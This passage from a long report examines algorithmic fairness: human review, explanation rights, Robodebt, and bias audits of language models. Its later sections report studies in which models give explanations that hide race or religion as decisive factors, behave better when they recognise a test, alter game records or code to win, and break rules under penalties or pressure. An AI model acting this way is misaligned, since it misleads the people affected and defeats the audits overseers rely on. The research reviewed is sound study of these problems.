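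A duty to provide human review can make a flawed system politically acceptable even if the review does not work. Legislators who distrust an algorithm may approve it because a person will check the results. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame a caseworker who did not choose it and had little power over it. The duty then produces the kind of symbolic compliance that Edelman found in employers' grievance procedures.

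Green applies this argument to a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is useless if it cannot affect a sentence, and that if it can, it raises the same worries about error and due process that the court claimed to have settled. This is slightly too simple, because a score could properly decide a borderline case without determining the rest. But a judge may not know how much a score influenced her. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led people to give more weight to risk without realising it.

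Some evidence favours human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect overrode many of a risk tool's errors. They had details of the new allegation, which may have helped them notice when a score made no sense. Human review is more likely to work when the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people from Italy and Germany act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which represented performance at work, and decided how much of a profitable investment to return to a lender, which represented repaying a loan.

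The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one of these applicants from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that did not use sex or nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

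The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI.

| | Choice by sex | Choice by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals often disagreed with the generic AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They still discriminated against women, because their disagreements did not cancel out the AI's bias.

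The Commission's summary of the experiment, by EU Policy Lab (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim but provides less support for the second, because it did not test the generic AI without a human. The professionals followed the AI's advice only loosely, so their choices were probably less biased against women than the AI's would have been.

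The incentives also differed from those of an overseer with a legal duty to prevent discrimination. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (about 91% accuracy compared with 85%). Even someone who disliked discrimination could therefore earn more by following the generic AI. But many real employers have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants did not express willingness to challenge their company's guidelines, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

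The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer would have to adopt the software provider's idea of fairness. It is hard to show that an overseer deferred too much to the software if nobody has settled what a fair result would have been. The paper concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only viable way to prove excessive deference.

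### What a company has to explain

Relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The GDPR entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain personal data equal weight. It also showed her a score indicating very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

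In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not told CK enough. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the authorities in Vienna declared that the company had done its duty, although it had given her no further information.

The case reached the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

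The words "actually applied" should rule out many surrogate explanations. Suppose a lender uses a model that relies on postcode but explains it with a surrogate based on income and years in work, which gives the same answer in 95% of cases. The surrogate may correctly predict that a customer will be refused, but it describes a procedure the lender did not use. A simplified account of the real procedure could still be acceptable, since the court did not demand a description of every step. The ruling does not settle how much a company may simplify, for example whether it may omit an input that rarely changes the result.

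Companies that tell customers how different data would have changed the result can also cherry-pick which changes to mention. Alice's lender, for example, did not mention that she would have got the loan if she were a man. Under the ruling, the company has to make clear which of her data it used, so she should at least learn that it used her sex.

The customer usually cannot check any of this herself, because she has no access to the model. A regulator or court can demand the evidence, but only if somebody pursues the case. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and she was still in litigation more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in her favour.

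### Assessing rights before a system is used

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) describes decisions about public benefits and asylum as especially sensitive. A private employer that screens job applicants generally does not have to do this assessment.

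The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must identify the people the system is likely to affect and the harm it could do them. It must explain how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies a national authority of the results but does not need the authority's approval to go ahead.

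The duty was due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 27 now applies from December 2, 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how organisations will comply with it.

An organisation can avoid the rights assessment if its system does not count as high-risk. The AI Act exempts from the high-risk category some systems that only prepare for a human decision or perform a narrow procedural task, but not those that profile people. SCHUFA likewise presented its score as a preparatory step, and similar disputes are likely under the AI Act.

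A bank could also easily provide the required description of human oversight without protecting anyone, by truthfully writing that a trained employee reviews every refusal. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that the authority should ask for evidence that those employees correct biased advice.

The closest existing model is the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. An organisation must consult the regulator before using the data if it concludes that its precautions would still leave a high risk. This gives it a reason to conclude that the remaining risk is low.

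British police carried out a similar assessment under UK law before using live facial recognition on crowds in South Wales. A court accepted the assessment in 2019, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights and had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. None of the studies discussed here counts how many projects such assessments have changed or stopped.

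Green proposes a stricter procedure for governments. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could not start using the algorithm until the justification had passed a public, democratic review. A weak justification could therefore stop a project, whereas Article 27 does not provide for stopping one over a weak assessment. But the reviewers would still depend on what the agency told them.

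### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had many of these safeguards on paper. The government introduced it in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. The welfare agency took a person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over 26 fortnights:

supposed undeclared income = (yearly earnings / 26) − income reported for the fortnight.

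If the result was positive, the agency inferred that the person had under-reported. It asked her to prove otherwise and demanded repayment if she could not.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She earned A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while unemployed, but the scheme would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. The calculation worked only for people with steady incomes, and the incomes of many people on benefits varied widely.

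Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, according to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, had intentionally misled another department's staff while they were preparing the proposal. Ministers approved the scheme based on a misleading description. A public review like the one Green proposes could also fail if it relied on a misleading description.

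People who received a notice could respond, which gave them something like a hearing, but they had to disprove an inference that the agency had no good reason to draw. The scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so some people needed payslips at least five years old.

By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the scheme's accuracy and legality. The agency paused it in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed.

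The anti-corruption commission found that another senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the royal commission, she did not mention the 2014 legal advice at a meeting in January 2017. The Ombudsman later received that advice together with a new, more favourable opinion. The royal commission judged that the new opinion was incorrect and that the lawyer had written it because of pressure. An accompanying explanation falsely stated that the scheme had changed since 2014, and officials withheld the lawyers' original instructions, which would have shown that it had not.

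The Ombudsman was much like an auditor who sees only the answers a company has prepared. Officials would have found it harder to manipulate an independent legal opinion on averaging, because it would have required only the text of the law and an accurate description of the calculation.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. From March 2017, some members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal against these rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people in the same position were unlikely to hear of them. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes lists four institutions that failed to hinder the scheme: the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's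 legal services.

Lawsuits finally forced the government to address whether averaging was lawful. Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt in 2019, and the government reduced it to zero before a judge could rule on averaging. In September 2019, while a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, was pending, the Solicitor-General advised the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The government conceded Amato's case that November, and later cancelled the debts and repaid the money.

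Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily. A class action settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds and cancelled debts, BTW Media reports. The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer either for prosecution because their admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

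IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes that the royal commission called the removal of the "human element" a key factor in the harm. But whether a human would have prevented the harm depends on what they checked. An employee who phoned the woman's former employer would have learned when she stopped working, while one who only checked the division by 26 would have approved the same unlawful debt.

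### Signs that a safeguard works

Override rates are a common test of human review. Green found official guidance under which a decision may count as solely automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often. A reviewer who never disagrees is suspicious, unless the algorithm is nearly always right. But a high override rate proves little either, because the overrides may be wrong. If an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 are wrong, one reviewer could override those 100 while another overrides 100 correct ones, and both would have the same override rate.

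| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Errors corrected | 10 | 70 |
| Correct recommendations reversed | 90 | 30 |
| Errors remaining after review | 180 | 60 |

Two review processes can have the same override rate of 10% even though one nearly doubles the number of errors. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. An agency that has to reach a target override rate could tell staff to reverse low-stakes decisions.

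A better test is to slip cases with known errors into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. An agency could undermine this by planting obvious mistakes or warning its staff. Even if the agency runs the test honestly, people must agree on which answers are right, which is hard when the dispute is about fairness.

Time per case can show when staff have too little time for careful review. An employee who handles 300 files in a working day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each. But an agency can raise the recorded time by having staff leave files open on their screens. An average can also hide rushed reviews. The same employee could spend half an hour on each of ten files and about 31 seconds on each of the other 290, and still average 90 seconds. Inspectors should compare the whole distribution with how long it takes to read a file.

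If no impact assessment has ever stopped or changed a project, the assessments may be a formality, or they may have discouraged staff from proposing bad projects. An organisation that wants to look strict can cancel a project it had already given up on, or propose an extreme version and then withdraw it. In Robodebt, the agency improved the procedure around the averaging but kept the averaging itself, although the pause in 2017 might have looked like a working safeguard. Comparing the plans before and after an assessment would show whether the organisation had dealt with the main objection.

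Remedies show that a complaint can change something, but an agency can also use them to protect a bad policy. If it wrongly demands money from 10,000 people and cancels the debts of all 500 who appeal, the other 9,500 still face demands for money they don't owe. The Australian government's decision to cancel Masterton's debt helped her but postponed a ruling that could have helped everyone else. An investigator should therefore ask whether, after each successful appeal, the agency looked for other people with the same problem and corrected their cases without waiting for them to complain.

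## Do language models pass bias tests while remaining biased?

The systems described so far mostly turn a fixed list of facts into a score or a yes-or-no answer. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can also read a whole CV and give reasons for a decision. Recruitment companies already use them to screen applicants. Many of these models answer questions about race and sex without apparent bias, yet researchers have repeatedly found that they treat people differently when only their race or sex differs. In recent hiring tests, they usually favour women and Black applicants.

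### How researchers test for bias

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, the attitudes a person states openly, from implicit bias, the automatic associations that only indirect tests reveal. Researchers also use both terms to describe what language models write, without claiming that the models have attitudes.

The simplest test for explicit bias is a direct question, such as whether women are bad at managing people. One benchmark (a standard set of test items) describes a Black and a white unemployed person and asks who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. The text doesn't contain the answer, so a model passes by responding that nobody can tell. A matched-CV test is indirect. It presents the same CV under names typical of different groups and compares the decisions, a method economists used on human employers long before language models existed. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and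 Li, 2025) sorts indirect tests into three kinds, based on word associations, longer pieces of writing and decisions.

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, which also teaches it the associations in that text. They then adjust it using examples and people's ratings of its answers, a process often called alignment. A rater can easily spot a sexist sentence and mark it down, but a rater who sees one CV rejected cannot tell whether a different name would have changed the result. Alignment can therefore remove offensive statements while leaving unequal decisions in place.

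*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024) argues more generally that this kind of adjustment mainly changes a model's responses to requests like those used in training, so the new behaviour largely disappears when the request is different enough. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise cites evidence that removing explicit bias may not affect implicit associations.

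### Associations beneath unbiased answers

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with OpenAI's GPT-4, which looked fair. On 98% of benchmark questions that lacked the necessary information, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell. It also showed little difference between groups on two other benchmarks.

The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with words. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. The score is

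(share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", five of them humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

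Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them. Some of the racial effect may come from the words "black" and "white" themselves, which have good and bad associations unrelated to people. The bias was smaller when the test used African names instead.

In their second test, a model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned each of them one of two roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person at a time. It agreed that a female student should study science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. A test that never makes a model choose between people can therefore miss bias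 in who gets the better role.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found an even sharper contrast in models of the same period. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts written in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were all negative, but when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, the adjectives were all positive.

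The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical murder trials they sentenced defendants who spoke the dialect to death more often. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had widened the gap between what the models wrote about African Americans and how they judged the dialect's speakers.

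These results come from an earlier generation of models, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats the dialect test. But the results still show a weakness in matched-CV tests that change only the name, because these tests hold the applicant's writing style constant, and writing style can also indicate race.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests why alignment can increase implicit bias. It compared the internal workings of models before and after alignment. When a word such as "black" could refer to either a colour or a race, the aligned models were less likely to represent race in the early stages of processing. Sun and colleagues think this probably keeps the models' safeguards from activating, because the models don't represent the request as being about race.

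### Hiring tests on newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), a large matched-CV study, is more reassuring about recent models. Its design follows the earlier field experiment with fictional applications to large US firms. The researchers gave 14 models pairs of otherwise identical profiles, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and asked whether to call each candidate. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level job postings. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap favours white or male candidates, and a negative gap favours Black or female candidates.

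| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates slightly more than the human employers in the field experiment did (1.6 points). None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white candidates, and nine significantly favoured Black ones, though two of those nine results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment first overcorrected the original bias and then moved closer to neutrality. Their data fit that explanation but do not test it, and GPT-3.5-turbo is their only model from 2023.

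A small average gap can also hide many unequal decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo called only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Llama-3.1-8B had a three-point gap in favour of Black candidates, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Even the most consistent of the newer models gave different answers in 547 pairs. Some of these reversals may be reactions to particular names rather than to race. They still violate the principle of treating like cases alike, and most of them cancel out in a comparison of average rates.

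The study used a short, simple request that named the company but did not describe it, and the models had to answer in one word. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such details matter a great deal. They started with simple tests from earlier research and added instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. These instructions reduced the gaps almost to zero.

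Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

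The largest gaps were about 12 points averaged over the anti-bias instructions, and up to 15 points with a single instruction. They always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, including with details about General Motors and Palantir. The researchers suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but removing the statements made little difference.

An 11-point gap in acceptance rates matters more when an employer accepts few people. Rates of 50% and 61% pass the four-fifths rule, but rates of 10% and 21% fail it, with an impact ratio of 0.48.

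A gap in either direction breaches formal equality, because the CVs are identical. Someone who believes in substantive equality might defend a preference for disadvantaged applicants if it were deliberate, but nobody chose this preference, and its size changed with the wording of the request.

The direction of the bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes scores that favour women as widespread in recent hiring tests, but it also cites a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the male-oriented language of job advertisements when it assessed candidates. Bai and colleagues had models choose between two applicants side by side. None of the three studies that tested newer models on CVs did this, so they cannot rule out that the older stereotypes persist in such comparisons.

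### Do association tests predict decisions?

Psychologists have long debated what the Implicit Association Test measures in people. Some think it detects prejudice a person cannot or will not admit. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, describe growing support for the view that it picks up patterns in a person's surroundings, such as which words often occur together. On that view, someone could know a stereotype and score highly without acting on it.

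The main evidence that language models' word associations are linked to their decisions comes from Bai and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 a word-association test and then a decision test. A one-point rise in the association score, which is the distance from neutral to the maximum, multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.7. That would raise a probability of 50% to about 73%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tests in the same conversation. Its first set of answers was in its context when it produced the second, so the link could partly reflect consistency with what it had just written. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge designing the decisions to mirror the word lists. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), they agreed with a review of human studies that, because results vary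 so much, the useful question is when implicit measures predict behaviour.

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before. They compared results with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
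| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the clearest evidence that reasoning can reduce these associations, because the OpenAI comparison used two different models. Across all the models, reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking race with guilt and almost no effect on associations with skin tone. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, which fits Sun and colleagues' account that ambiguous words fail to activate the safeguards.

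These association scores are poor predictors of decisions in the hiring tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a strongly stereotyped average score, yet it favoured Black candidates in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Llama 3.3 70B also had a high score, but in Gao and colleagues' study it showed no clear racial gap and favoured women. An auditor using these scores to predict which CVs the two models would reject would have got the direction wrong.

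The scores average many stereotypes, including ones about religion and health, so a more specific score might predict better. Association tests may also be more relevant to other uses, such as writing stories or suggesting who should do which task. Bai and colleagues recommend using them to decide what to investigate next, which seems right. A score alone, whether high or low, does not establish whether a model discriminates in hiring.

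### What stated reasoning leaves out

A language model can still be opaque when it explains its decision in ordinary words, because the explanation is also generated text and may leave out what changed the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text that hinted at a particular answer, and the models often switched to that answer and justified it without mentioning the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later tests in which reasoning models even denied receiving a hint that had influenced them.

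*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models disclosed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a test of 12 open models in which about 40% to 90% of explanations were faithful, depending more on the model's training than on its size. Both results concern planted hints, so they don't measure how often models' explanations omit the influence of race or sex.

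Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet, with its reasoning switched on, changed its decision when only the indicated race or sex changed. Neither race nor sex appeared as a factor in any of its explanations. Keyword searches and a review by another language model found no mention of either in the biased decisions of three other models.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. A language model read a few applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. The system then edited hundreds or thousands of applications to add or remove each factor. It flagged a factor if it significantly changed the tested model's decisions and that model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

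Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one loan application, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other. It called the applicant's debt a serious concern in the rejected version, but said good credit outweighed the same debt in the approved one. Neither explanation cited religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion flipped the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases.

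In hiring, the hidden effects of sex and race were mostly 3 to 5 points. In all three tasks, they consistently favoured women and minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues think the true effects are probably larger because their method discards borderline cases. But keeping only significant results can exaggerate individual effects, and a third of the reported effects had confidence intervals that included zero, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single estimate.

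Grok 4.1 Fast was an exception, mentioning race in 67.5% of its explanations on one race-related factor, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions, Grok often mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the method counts that as disclosure even if the background did affect the decision.

A language model's misleading explanation has a similar effect to a surrogate model chosen to make an unfair model look fair, because the applicant gets a plausible, neutral reason that isn't the whole explanation. But a language model can produce such an explanation without anyone intending to mislead. A company that knows about the problem and still gives applicants these explanations bears more responsibility. Under the CJEU's ruling on automated credit decisions, a company must explain the procedure it actually applied, so an explanation that omits a decisive factor would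 probably not be enough.

Some researchers think these tests judge stated reasoning too harshly. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A short explanation always leaves something out, and the parts it includes may be accurate. That defence is weaker when the explanation omits a protected characteristic. An applicant who learns that her debts affected the decision, but not that her religion did, lacks the fact she would need to contest it.

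### Editing race and sex inside a model

Because written instructions worked unreliably, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models' internal calculations. A model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for short texts about people of each race, then took the difference between the averages. This difference, called a direction, shows how the activations vary with race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

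While the model reads a CV, the method resets its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For one direction, with v for the activation, u for the direction (scaled to length 1) and b for the midpoint, the edited activation is

v − (v · u − b) × u.

If texts with white names average 3 along the race direction and texts with Black names average −1, the midpoint is 1. The edit sets every CV's value along that direction to 1, whatever the name, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied this edit at every stage of processing.

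The edit reduced the gaps in four open models to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one point. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test slightly, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The average acceptance rate in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked when the CV indicated race only through a college. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that gap even though the researchers had derived the race direction from different texts.

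An employer that uses a model only through a developer's online service cannot make this edit, though the developer could. The researchers tested only Black and white candidates and only men and women, so age and disability would need separate work. Sun and colleagues also found that models can become more biased when they fail to represent race. Making a model ignore race when it judges a CV may be sensible, but the same edit could make it worse at recognising a discriminatory request. Karvonen and Marks did not test for that.

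### Which tests hold up best?

A model's decisions are better evidence of how it will treat a company's applicants than its opinions or word associations. Counterfactual pairs of inputs, which differ in only one characteristic, can show whether that characteristic changed the decision. The pairs need careful checking because an edit can change something else as well. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model write their pairs, and they discarded 42% of the suggested factors in a quality check for this reason.

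Even perfectly matched pairs can reveal only unequal treatment. In the loan task, two of the models approved applicants with better English 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more often. A lender could pass a name-swap test and still turn away many immigrants because of their English, so it also needs to compare approval rates across groups of its real applicants.

The test's context should match the intended use. This includes the company description, the instructions, the number of places and whether the model reasons before it answers, since each changed the results in at least one study. If an employer will use the model to rank applicants, the test should make the model compare them. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* warns that there is no agreed way to choose which requests to test, so a determined tester can easily find a large effect. A company could just as easily choose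 requests that show none. The remedies for metric shopping apply too, especially choosing the scenarios in advance and publishing the full range of results.

Internal measurements can help explain a gap found by comparing pairs. The gap in the college test could have reflected prestige or location rather than race, but editing the race direction removed most of it, which makes race the more likely explanation. Internal measurements are also useful because some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use and behave better in the test.

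The newest model in these studies came out in April 2026, and Gao and colleagues tested only the small version of GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off. An employer who adopts a newer or larger model would have to repeat the tests, because the size and even the direction of the gaps varied between models.

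## Is this specification gaming, and would a better specification stop it?

In specification gaming, an optimiser finds a way to pass a written test without achieving the value that the test stands in for. For example, researchers trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points. The boat went round in circles, hitting the same targets over and over. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it scored higher than any human player but completely failed to race.

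Many of the cases in earlier sections have the same structure.

| | Boat race | Interviewing firm | Lender with a flattering surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended value | Winning the race | A real chance for capable people | A true account of how the lender decides |
| Written test | Points | Equal interview rates | An explanation that matches most decisions |
| Optimiser | The training process | The firm, or its algorithm | The lender |
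| What passes the test | Circling to hit targets | Picking minority applicants at random | A surrogate fairer than the real model |

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a more general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Equal interview rates, for example, are weaker evidence about a firm that has arranged its interviews to produce them than about one that doesn't know anyone is counting.

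Gaming a test is different from lying about the result. A company that falsifies its answers to an auditor has failed the test and hidden the failure, which better audits can expose. The interviewing firm can report truthfully and still pass an audit that only counts interviews. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction when it compares companies with AI systems. A company pursuing profit may break the law where nobody can detect it, or it may find a loophole, which the paper likens to specification gaming.

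### Who is the optimiser?

The optimiser is sometimes the company, which wants profit and treats the fairness test as an obstacle. Sometimes it is a training process, which adjusts a model to score well on the target the developer chose. It can also be the trained model, if it can plan and act on its own.

*Winning at All Cost* (2025), for example, gave language models a game of tic-tac-toe that was difficult or impossible to win by ordinary play. Some models altered the record of the game, and others changed the code that ran it. Small changes to the instructions, such as adding the word "creative", could greatly change how readily the models did this. No company gained from these tricks, and the researchers had not trained the models to perform them.

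The remedies that can work depend on who or what is optimising. A fine gives a company a reason to change its behaviour, but a training process needs a different target. With models that act for themselves, threats can backfire. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested the kind of AI agents that companies use for tasks such as procurement. With no other incentives, most of the models always complied with a rule that used the word "requires". Adding a stated penalty for breaking the rule substantially reduced compliance in every model. Pressure from a manager also caused large failures. These agents broke rules outright instead of gaming them, but an employer that gives an agent both a fairness rule and a hiring target should expect the two to compete.

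### Equality by making one group worse off

Levelling down makes a system more equal by making the better-off group worse off. It is the clearest case of specification gaming in which nobody is trying to deceive. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

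Suppose 1,000 patients in each group will develop cancer, and the system identifies 90% of the white patients and 70% of the Black patients. A hospital wants equal true positive rates, and all three changes in the table achieve that.

| | White patients identified | Black patients identified | Gap, in points | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 900 | 700 | 20 | 400 |
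| Lower the higher rate | 700 | 700 | 0 | 600 |
| Meet in the middle | 800 | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| Raise the lower rate | 900 | 900 | 0 | 200 |

If the hospital lowers the higher rate, the system misses 200 more cancers among white patients and still misses the same 300 among Black patients. It passes the fairness test, and a system that found 400 more cancers would do no better on that test.

An algorithm has a reason to lower the higher rate, because developers usually tell it to equalise the groups while keeping as many predictions correct as possible. Suppose the system gives each patient an accurate probability p of developing cancer and flags everyone above 0.5. Flagging one more patient finds p cancers on average and costs 1 − 2p correct predictions, so the cost per extra cancer found is

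(1 − 2p) / p.

Flagging patients with p = 0.45 loses only about 0.2 correct predictions for each extra cancer found. At p = 0.1 the loss is 8, because most of the newly flagged patients are healthy. So once the algorithm has flagged the borderline Black patients, finding more cancers among the rest reduces accuracy much more. But it can also narrow the gap by removing the flag from white patients with p = 0.55. This loses only about 0.2 correct predictions for each extra cancer missed, so it satisfies the test with less loss of accuracy.

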